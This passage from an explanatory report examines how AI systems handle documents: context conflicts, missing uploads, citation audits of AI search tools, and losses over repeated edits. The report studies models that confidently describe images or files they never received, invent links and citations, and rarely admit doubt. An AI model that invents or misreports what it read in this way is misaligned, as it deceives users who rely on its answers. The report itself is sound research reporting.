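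The conflict usually affects only a small part of the answer. In "You must give six weeks' notice before you move out", the document and the model's training may conflict only at "six" and perhaps "weeks". Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FIDES* by running models with and without the document and comparing the two runs at every token. Corrections based on their conflict score were 3.3 times as large for tokens that carried the answer as for other tokens, and correction size distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.923.

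### Making the document count for more

Contrastive decoding uses the difference between the two runs to strengthen the document's influence. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score. If *z*<sub>doc</sub> is a token's score with the document and *z*<sub>none</sub> its score without it, the corrected score is

*z* = (1 + *α*) *z*<sub>doc</sub> − *α* *z*<sub>none</sub>.

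The setting *α* determines the strength of the correction. Suppose the only candidates are "six" and "one", with these scores:

| | "six" | "one" | Probability of "six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the handbook | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40% |
| Without the handbook | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Corrected, *α* = 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.35 | 60% |

The handbook had made "six" much more likely, but still less likely than the answer the model learned in training. The correction raises the probability of "six" further, making it the more likely answer.

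Earlier methods apply one value of *α* to the whole answer, so they also alter words that were not in dispute. FIDES sets *α* separately for each token, based on how far the two runs differ in their probabilities and hidden states, and how much the model's prediction changes between its middle and final layers. The next table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the document's answer on three sets of altered passages.

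| Method | NQ-Swap | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 70.2% | 72.9% | 70.5% |
| CAD (fixed *α*) | 81.6% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| AdaCAD (*α* set for each answer) | 84.2% | 86.7% | 84.8% |
| FIDES (*α* set for each token) | 88.2% | 90.6% | 89.3% |

Yu and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. FIDES followed the document most often in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, beating ordinary RAG by 14 to 28 percentage points. Its main drawback is that it runs the model twice for every token.

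The evidence that a fixed *α* harms the rest of the answer is less clear. CAD lowered Llama's overall exact-match score on NQ-Swap from 34.5% to 30.3%, which fits that explanation, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. The overall score covers each question both with and without the document. Llama with CAD scored 81.6% with the document, so if the two groups were the same size, its overall score would be above 40% even with every answer in the other group wrong.

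Developers can also train a model on altered documents, and Ju and colleagues built their dataset for this purpose. An earlier method, KAFT, fine-tunes a model on a mixture of altered and irrelevant passages. Ye and colleagues tested whether such training protects Llama 3 8B against distraction by making 30% of the retrieved material irrelevant. Accuracy fell by 18.4 points with ordinary prompting, 16.7 points with KAFT and 9.5 points with RAAT, another training method. In Yu and colleagues' tests of conflict, CLEAR, which also needs training, raised Llama's score on NQ-Swap from 70.2% to 82.5%. FIDES raised it more without any training.

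*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small control for each feed-forward layer, where much of a model's factual knowledge appears to be stored. The control multiplies the layer's output by a number that depends on the current hidden state, before that output is added to the hidden state. A number below 1 weakens the influence of parametric knowledge, and a number above 1 strengthens it. Reinforcement learning trains the controls by rewarding faithful answers. They add less than 0.01% to the number of trainable weights, and SPARK beat competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard RAG tasks. The gains of FIDES are much larger, but the two are not comparable because ordinary RAG tasks contain fewer conflicts than tests made entirely of altered passages.

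### When the document is wrong

A model that always follows its documents will repeat their mistakes. If the search returns the 2019 handbook, FIDES makes the model more likely to answer "four weeks". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can follow wrong evidence and does not check whether a document is true. In a test where every altered passage counts as the right source, following the passages more closely always looks like an improvement.

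Ye and colleagues tried to make the model weigh a document against its own knowledge. Their system, TCR, estimates whether a passage is relevant to the question and factually consistent with it, and whether the model could answer without help, then gives the model these three estimates as additional input. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, documents filled gaps in the model's knowledge 21.4 percentage points more often with TCR than with ordinary prompting, and misleading documents displaced correct knowledge 29.3 points less often.

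Whether such a detector helps depends on how often documents are misleading. Ye and colleagues' analysis gives the error rate as

(1 − *ρ*)[(1 − *f*)*ε* + *fβ*] + *ρ*[(1 − *m*)*β* + *mζ*],

where *ρ* is the share of documents that mislead, *f* is the share of good documents that set off a false alarm, and *m* is the share of misleading ones that the detector misses. The error rates are *ε* for a good document without an alarm, *β* after any alarm, and *ζ* after a missed misleading document.

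Suppose *f* is 10%, *m* is 20%, *ε* is 5%, *β* is 15% and *ζ* is 80%. If one document in ten is misleading, the detector lowers the error rate from 12.5% to 8.2%. If only one in a hundred is misleading, the detector raises the rate from about 5.8% to 6.2%, because false alarms on good documents cause more errors than it prevents. With these figures, the detector helps only if more than about 2% of documents are misleading. A system that searches the open web probably needs the detector, but one that searches a housing association's well-kept handbook might do better without it.

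Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, argue that the right choice depends on what the user wants. Someone asking what a contract contains needs the model to follow it, errors included. Someone asking a medical question may want the model to reject a false web page. Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, compares three runs: one with the user's ordinary prompt, one told to follow the document, and one without the document. For each possible next token *v*,

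*p*<sub>final</sub>(*v*) ∝ *p*<sub>user</sub>(*v*) × (*p*<sub>doc</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>memory</sub>(*v*))<sup>*λ*</sup>.

A positive *λ* favours the document and a negative one favours parametric knowledge. For example, if the ordinary prompt makes "six" and "one" equally likely, and "six" gets 80% in the document run and 10% in the memory run, its final probability is 86% with *λ* = 0.5 and 14% with *λ* = −0.5. The software chooses *λ* according to the user's instructions, how certain each run's answer is, and how well the evidence supports the favoured source. In clear cases, it skips this calculation and returns the memory answer.

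Jin and colleagues tested five models on six datasets of 500 questions each. When they told the models to put truth above the document, the method recovered up to 65.4 percentage points more correct answers than ordinary RAG on the datasets with misleading documents. When they told the models to follow the document, the method followed it at least as well as ordinary RAG did.

The 65.4-point gain comes from datasets built so that the document contradicted the true answer. The method would do worse where what the model learned in training is less reliable than the document. In the tenancy example, a model may answer "one month" confidently and consistently because most leases require that, but its training gave it no information about this landlord's rules. Another approach, which Ye and colleagues mention in their review, is to show the user the answer from each source. "The handbook requires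 six weeks, although one month is more common" gives the tenant a reason to check that the handbook is current.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

The search may find a passage about where to send the notice, but nothing about the notice period. The model should then reply that the passages don't give the period. Instead, it may fall back on "one month" or take a number from the passage, such as the two days allowed for returning the keys.

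In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues compared models' errors with sufficient and insufficient documents, where "sufficient" meant containing enough information for a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well with sufficient documents, but with insufficient ones they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The documents apparently made the model much more likely to answer, even though they lacked the information it needed.

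To decide when the model should abstain, the researchers then combined its confidence with a judgement of whether the documents contained enough information to answer. This raised by 2–10% the share of the model's answers that were correct. Such a filter addresses a problem that contrastive decoding may worsen, because strengthening the document's influence can also strengthen the influence of an irrelevant number in it.

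Newer models still have this problem. Jin and colleagues cite FaithEval, a benchmark of 4,900 examples that includes unanswerable, inconsistent and altered passages. Even strong models often failed to stay faithful to the passages they were given. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for further information on health questions much less than GPT-5.2 did. This made its answers more precise when it had the information it needed, but was a weakness when information might be missing.

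### When the answer is buried in a long document

The housing association could avoid the search by giving the model the whole handbook, but the model may then fail to use the relevant passage. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was about 76% when that document came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it was last. With no documents, the model got 56% right, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth document.

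GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, and its successors accept much longer inputs. However, a model may still fail to use a passage that fits within its input limit. Irrelevant text can also interfere, as it did in Ye and colleagues' distraction test.

A missed exception is particularly hard to detect. Suppose page 3 of the handbook requires six weeks' notice, but page 47 requires twelve from tenants in furnished flats. If the model tells a tenant in a furnished flat to give six weeks' notice, page 3 appears to support the answer, so a grader that looks for a supporting sentence would pass it. Dividing the handbook into shorter sections makes each one easier for the model to process but also separates the rule from its exception.

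### Files that never arrived

If a tenant uploads a lease and asks for a summary but the upload fails, the model receives only the request. It may still describe a typical lease as though it had read the tenant's. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay credited to the model Claude, lists several ways a model can miss some or all of a document: a scanned PDF may contain no machine-readable text, a link may lead to a login page, or software may cut off a file that is too long. Often the model's input doesn't indicate the failure, and the user's message still mentions an attachment.

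OpenAI tests for this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to Hetzscholdt, OpenAI's o3 model confidently answered 86.7% of the questions without the images, while GPT-5 did so for 9%. This improvement was partly reversed in GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as more likely than previous models to invent answers about missing images. The update attributes part of the increase to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", because a model that follows them cannot say that the image is missing. Developers who require a fixed format should therefore include a value for missing input.

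Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Mirage*, which used a broader test. They gave models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 visual questions from 20 categories with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions that are common in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. This does not contradict the 9% for GPT-5, because the two tests use different questions and definitions. But the 9% is a poor guide to what happens when other images are missing.

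The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, without providing any images. "Normal" was among the common answers, but overall the model more often invented a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

A correct answer does not prove that a model used the image it was given. Four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual scores on six visual benchmarks when researchers removed the images. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It learned to exploit patterns in the questions, and on unseen questions from that benchmark it beat the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. With the images removed, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the researchers told it that there was no image and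 asked it to guess. Testing a model by asking it to guess may therefore underestimate how much it can answer without images.

These measurements concern images, and there is less evidence about missing text files. The remedy is similar in both cases, because the software that handles the upload can detect a failure more reliably than the model can. It could show the user how many pages the model received, or block a request that mentions an attachment when there is none. Hetzscholdt also suggests requiring answers to quote the source. Software would have to check the quotations against the file, since a model can invent those too.

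### A records assistant in seven hospitals

An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined Epic's IP Insights, a document assistant in everyday use that summarises patients' electronic records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters across a seven-hospital system.

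They built an automated detector that splits each summary into separate claims and flags hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with physicians' judgements on 96.95% of 295 claims. They then ran it on the other 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

The true rate is uncertain because the detector makes mistakes. In the small check, it disagreed with physicians on about 3% of claims. If the same held for all the claims, the true rate could be as low as roughly 9% if the mistakes were all false alarms, or as high as roughly 15% if they were all misses. The detector's accuracy is also uncertain, because the check covered only five summaries.

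On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes, so its summaries depended heavily on which notes it selected. Yesil Science describes this as ignoring more than 94% of the record. The percentage doesn't measure how many important facts the tool missed, because a good summary can leave out many routine or repetitive notes. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so which facts a doctor saw depended partly on chance.

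An earlier study by Asgari and colleagues found a much lower rate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians in that study checked 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by language models and judged 1.47% to be hallucinated. They considered 44% of those hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The omission rate was 3.45%. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences and relied on human reviewers, while the hospital study counted smaller claims and used software, so the eightfold difference in rates does not measure the difference between the tools.

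In the hospital study's survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. Clinicians who check have to find about seven suspect claims among 60 by going back to the record that the tool was meant to save them from reading.

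## Can the citations of AI search tools be trusted?

Chatbots that search the web usually add links to their answers so that readers can check claims without repeating the search. But the links are weak evidence that an answer is right. When researchers compared individual claims with the pages cited for them, they found that the cited pages did not support about 30% of the claims in one chatbot's medical answers in 2025. The figure for Google's AI Overviews in 2026 was 33%.

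### Four questions about a citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, gives three tests for a citation. The source should be real, support the particular statement, and be adequate for the reader's purpose. For a simple factual question, a page is adequate mainly if it is correct and up to date. A further question is whether the model relied on the page.

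An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports two examples from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above the ordinary search results. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which correctly lists him. In the other case, the page supported the answer but was false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about winning a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, Google named him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and mentioned his victory.

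Reliance is the hardest of the four to test. A model may write a fact from memory and attach a page that happens to agree. The citation supports the sentence, but the answer might not change if the page were corrected. The experiments described earlier tested reliance directly by altering passages, but outsiders can't rewrite the pages that a commercial search tool reads. Germain's hoax was in effect a small test of reliance. The championship had no other source, so the model almost certainly took it from his post.

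For ordinary answers, even careful auditors have to guess which text the model used. Webb (2026) acknowledges in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Google may use parts of a page other than the passage it links to, or pages it does not list. Audits of commercial tools therefore mostly measure whether a page supports a claim, which is easier to observe than whether the model took the claim from that page.

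### Do the links lead to the right page?

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review, reports a test of eight AI search tools that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published in March 2025. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. They gave each excerpt to every tool, asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, and graded the 1,600 replies by hand.

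More than 60% of the replies were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In 154 of 200 cases, Grok 3's link led to an error page, sometimes even when it had identified the article correctly. More than half of Gemini's replies also contained a broken or invented link, but this was much less common with the other tools. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

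Some publishers had blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for the tools, so a tool could not always read the article. In those cases, it should have declined to answer. Access did not guarantee a correct answer. The owner of the San Francisco Chronicle had a content agreement with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper and gave no link for that one.

The researchers acknowledge that few people use a search tool to trace excerpts, and they ran each query only once. Their results show how badly the AI search tools of early 2025 handled a task that ordinary search did well, but they are a poor guide to how often links in answers to everyday questions are dead.

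### Do the pages support the claims?

Even when a link works, the reader still has to check whether the page supports the claim. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built software to do this for medical answers. The Stanford-led study, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, covered seven language models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors also independently assessed whether the sources supported the statements, and their judgements backed up the software's.

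Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

Legal research tools search a collection of cases and statutes instead of the open web, so invented or dead links should be rare. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) by putting about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. By that standard, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. One answer presented the "undue burden"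 test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The older cases that set out the test are real, so a lawyer who followed a link to one would have found apparent support. These figures apply only to the 2024 products.

### Long research reports

Several chatbots also offer a "deep research" mode, in which the model plans its own searches, reads many pages and writes a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five such modes and four ordinary AI search tools on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these questions, 168 concerned debated issues, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Software split the answers into statements and downloaded the listed sources, and GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement.

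The table shows the five research modes, with GPT-5's ordinary search for comparison.

| System | Statements per answer | Relevant statements that no listed page supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 142 | 12.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 35 | 58.9% | 31% |
| Gemini, deep research | 24 | 53.6% | 50% |
| YouChat, deep research | 53 | 74.6% | 72% |
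| Copilot, Think Deeper | 37 | 90.2% | 62% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30 | 97.5% | 58% |

GPT-5 did far better in its research mode than in ordinary search. Its average research report still contained about 15 unsupported statements, and about 40 of its nearly 200 citations did not support their sentences. A reader would have to open most of the links to find the faulty ones. A long list of sources did not indicate quality, since YouChat listed 57 pages per report but cited only a third of them.

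Some of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about seven relevant statements and about six citations, more than half of which were accurate. If 97.5% of those statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must have been attached to introductions and asides. Four measures of GPT-5's research mode were exactly 87.5% or 12.5%, which would be an odd coincidence over 303 reports. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. About 15% of the links could not be opened, often because of a paywall, and a statement supported only by such a page would have counted as unsupported. The ranking of the systems is therefore less secure than the general finding that most research modes made many claims their own sources did not support.

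### Answers about the news

Software can compare a sentence with a page, but it is worse at noticing when an answer leaves out essential context. Journalists graded the answers in the largest audit of news answers, which was published in October 2025 and run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. DW, a broadcaster that covered the study, gives "Can Trump run for a third term?" as a typical question.

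The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, and about 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. Reuters (2025) reported that 81% of the answers had a problem when minor faults were included.

Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's responses and in below 25% for each of the other three assistants. If all four assistants supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

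The graders worked for the kind of organisation whose reporting the assistants use, and the EBU was pressing regulators to act against the companies at the time. The graders also judged whether an answer gave enough context and separated opinion from fact, and reasonable editors differ on these judgements. The 45% therefore covers much more than false statements, though neither point makes the accuracy findings wrong.

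### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. In February 2026, the AI company Oumi tested them for the New York Times on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, repeating a test it had run in October 2025. The Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

Oumi then checked the sources. Most citations in an Overview link to a particular passage on a page. Oumi collected these passages with software and used a model called HallOumi++ to assess whether they supported each claim in the Overview. Oumi could do this for 1,609 of the February answers. Webb reports that the passages supported 67% of 4,876 claims. Of the answers, 39% were right and fully supported, while 52% were right but included at least one unsupported claim.

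One of Google's three objections was that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers. Its makers estimated that about 3% of its questions have a real fault, so faulty questions could account for up to a third of the answers that Oumi marked wrong. They could not affect Oumi's findings about whether the citations supported the Overviews, because Oumi based those on the cited passages, not the answer key.

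Google also complained that one AI model was grading another. Oumi staff checked the grader by hand and found few mistakes, but Webb describes a sample of only 25 accurate Overviews. A more serious weakness is that the grader saw only the linked passages. It counted a claim as unsupported even if the support was two paragraphs further down the page, where a reader who opened the link could have found it. The cited pages therefore probably support more than 67% of the claims.

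The third objection was that people do not search for the sort of thing SimpleQA covers. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called this "somewhat valid" in Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so AI Overviews may well do better on everyday ones. Google could settle the question by publishing independently checked figures for real searches, but David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that it had not done so.

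The objection applies most strongly to the Times's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That is roughly the result of applying a 9% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51.5% of a representative set of real queries produced an AI Overview. That would halve the estimate to about 26 million an hour, and a lower error rate on easier questions would reduce it further, by an unknown amount.

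### Is the cited page itself right?

A page that supports a claim may be wrong. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. One of the three pages Google cited was a Wikipedia article that gave both years, so it supported the wrong answer as well as the correct one.

AI search tools also choose different pages from ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. On average, only 18% of the pages that either an AI Overview or the ordinary Google results offered for a query appeared in both. The Overviews drew less on popular websites and on government and educational ones, and were less consistent when the researchers repeated a query. For political queries, 93.8% of which produced an Overview, the researchers judged the AI tools' sources less credible. In September 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up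 content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* reported a similar concern from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF).

Some of the cited pages are themselves the work of language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, and the detector makes mistakes, but a reader who treats it as an independent human source is mistaken about what the citation is worth. (How invented references spread in this way is the subject of a later section.)

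A cited page can also be accurate but not apply to the person asking. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Its staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied throughout. Such an answer could match an official page about voting in England word for word and still mislead a voter in Scotland.

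### Why the figures differ so much

One short answer can get very different scores depending on what is measured. Venkit and colleagues illustrate their measures with an answer that has seven statements, six of them relevant, and lists five sources. Four of its seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 57%. There are ten cases in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its "thoroughness" is 40%. Only one of the six relevant statements has no support in any source, so 17% of them are unsupported, but an auditor who graded the answer as a whole would fail it.

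Whether support is measured per claim or per whole answer matters more as answers get longer. If each claim has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is fully supported 34% of the time and one with ten claims only 3% of the time. But real errors are not independent. More than half of GPT-4o's medical answers were fully supported, although 30% of its statements were not, which suggests that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers.

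| Audit | Task | Grader | Result by claim | Result by whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | trace an excerpt to its article | people | – | over 60% wrong |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o with search | common medical questions | software, with checks by doctors | about 30% unsupported | nearly half not fully supported |
| Venkit and colleagues, research modes | debates and expert questions | GPT-5 | 12.5–97.5% unsupported | – |
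| EBU | questions about the news | journalists | – | 45% with a significant issue |
| Webb, Gemini 3 | hard factual questions | HallOumi++ and GPT-5 | 33% unsupported | 61% wrong or not fully supported |

The tasks also differ in difficulty, because some auditors set out to find weaknesses. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports on an audit of five chatbots that appears to have used adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out errors. Results from such prompts show that a fault exists but overstate how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

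Model graders make errors of their own. When two people repeated 100 of GPT-5's judgements for *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between their labels and the model's was 0.62. If the people and the model had each found support in half of the cases, they would have disagreed on about 19 of the 100. Human graders are slower, so they judge fewer answers, but they can notice a missing caveat that comparing sentences would not reveal.

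### Have the tools improved?

AI Overviews have become more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between Oumi's two tests, and with more than 4,000 questions, that rise is too large to be chance. A faulty answer key would have lowered both figures by about the same amount. The rise also fits the FACTS test with a search tool, where Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

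Support may have got worse over the same months. Oumi could compare the sources of both versions on only 158 questions. Answers that were right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, while those that were right but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. The Times gave the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* later did the same, but Webb's breakdown shows that they are shares of all 158. As shares of the correct answers, they are 42% and 60%. A fall of 14 points is probably more than chance in a sample this size. But if Google had begun linking to shorter passages, Oumi would have recorded a fall even if the pages supported the answers as well as before.

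The BBC and EBU studies used the same method, at most about a year apart. In the first round, in December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed answers to 100 questions and found significant issues in 51% of them, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The figure in the second round was 45%, but that round also added 17 countries and many languages, so the difference between the two totals does not show how much the tools themselves changed. The EBU wanted to repeat the exercise regularly. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

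Older measurements give little sign that citation support has steadily improved. An early version of the medical study, described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, found that 30% of statements from GPT-4 with retrieval were unsupported, the same rounded figure as the final paper gives for GPT-4o with web search. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford had people grade the answers that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat gave to 1,450 queries. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports that about 75% of the citations supported their statements. Venkit and colleagues found that 40–68% did so for the ordinary search tools from Bing, Perplexity and You.com in August 2025. This doesn't prove a decline, because the questions were different and GPT-5 may be a stricter grader than the people Liu hired.

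Liu's team also found that the answers people rated most fluent and useful tended to have the weakest support, because text copied closely from a page reads awkwardly but is easy to verify. Better writing could therefore make citations less reliable unless developers also train models to stay close to their sources. Nobody has yet repeated Oumi's comparison on Gemini 3.5, which Google launched in May 2026, or on Gemini 4. Full Fact plans to publish more rounds of its benchmark over the next year, using the same criteria.

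## What happens to facts when a text passes through models many times?

A text often passes through a model more than once. A user may ask for twenty edits to the same report, and software that works on a long task may summarise its own summaries. If each pass preserves a share *p* of the facts, and no later pass restores a lost one, then *n* passes preserve

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each pass preserves 99% of the facts, 82% remain after 20 passes and 37% after 100. If each pass preserves 95%, 36% remain after 20 passes and under 1% after 100.

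The formula assumes that every fact has the same chance of being lost in every pass. In experiments, early passes usually do more damage than later ones, so a forecast based on the first pass tends to overstate the eventual loss, though that loss can still be large.

### Twenty edits to one document

Microsoft researchers measured such losses with a test called DELEGATE-52 (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, 2026). The test has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each set comes with 5 to 10 editing tasks.

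Grading an edit normally requires someone to write out the correct result. The researchers avoided this by making every edit reversible. In one task, a model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, without seeing the original, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

Software compares the returned document with the original using rules written for each field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg does not. General-purpose comparisons were poor substitutes for these rules. On the harder cases, even ratings by GPT-5.4 explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores.

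The researchers put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits, on each set. The last column of the table shows how much would survive all ten if every round trip preserved the same share as the first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that is 0.968<sup>10</sup>, or 72%.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Formula's prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
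| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 1% |

The three best models lost an average of 25% over 20 edits, and all 19 models lost an average of 50%. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Python programming was the only field in which most models scored at least 98%, meaning they returned the documents almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high in 11 of the 52 fields.

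The averages don't show sudden failures. Round trips that cut the score by ten points or more caused 86% of Gemini's total loss, although 62% of its runs had no such drop. A user would therefore be more likely to get back a document that is nearly intact or badly damaged than one with a fifth of its content spoiled.

Weaker models mostly deleted material, which a user may notice because the document gets shorter. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, deletion accounted for only 22–27% of the loss. The rest came from content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice.

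### Why the losses slow down

All the models in the table did better than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that some documents lose content more easily than others. Suppose half of all documents lose nothing in any round trip, while the other half lose 10% of their remaining content each time. The average after one round trip is 95%, so the formula predicts 60% after ten. The true average is 67%, because half the documents are still intact and the other half retain about 35% of their content.

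Laban and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results are consistent with it. Gemini had a sudden failure in 6.5% of runs on the first round trip. If that risk had stayed the same, 49% of runs would have had one by the tenth trip, but only 38% did, perhaps because the documents most likely to fail had already failed. Documents also differed in difficulty. After one round trip, GPT-5.2 scored 97.3% on science and engineering files but 89.9% on everyday documents such as calendars.

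Repeated edits are another reason. Each set had only 5 to 10 tasks, so most runs had to reuse some within ten round trips, and repeating an edit does less new damage. In a separate experiment, four GPT models made and reversed the same edit ten times. GPT-5.4 ended at 87%, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. The other three models also did about 20 points better when repeating one task.

Both explanations probably apply. No task repeats in the first five round trips, yet GPT-5.4 was already at 79% by then, above the predicted 75%. Gemini stayed within two percentage points of the formula's prediction for the first six round trips, and most of the gap opened later, when repeats were more common. People whose requests keep changing may therefore see larger losses than the test suggests.

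In an extended test of 100 edits, the damage continued more slowly, with GPT-5.4 falling to 66% after 50 edits and 59% after 100.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

The next table shows how GPT-5.4's scores changed with the conditions. The two tests of document length used only five fields and no irrelevant files, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
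|---|---|---|
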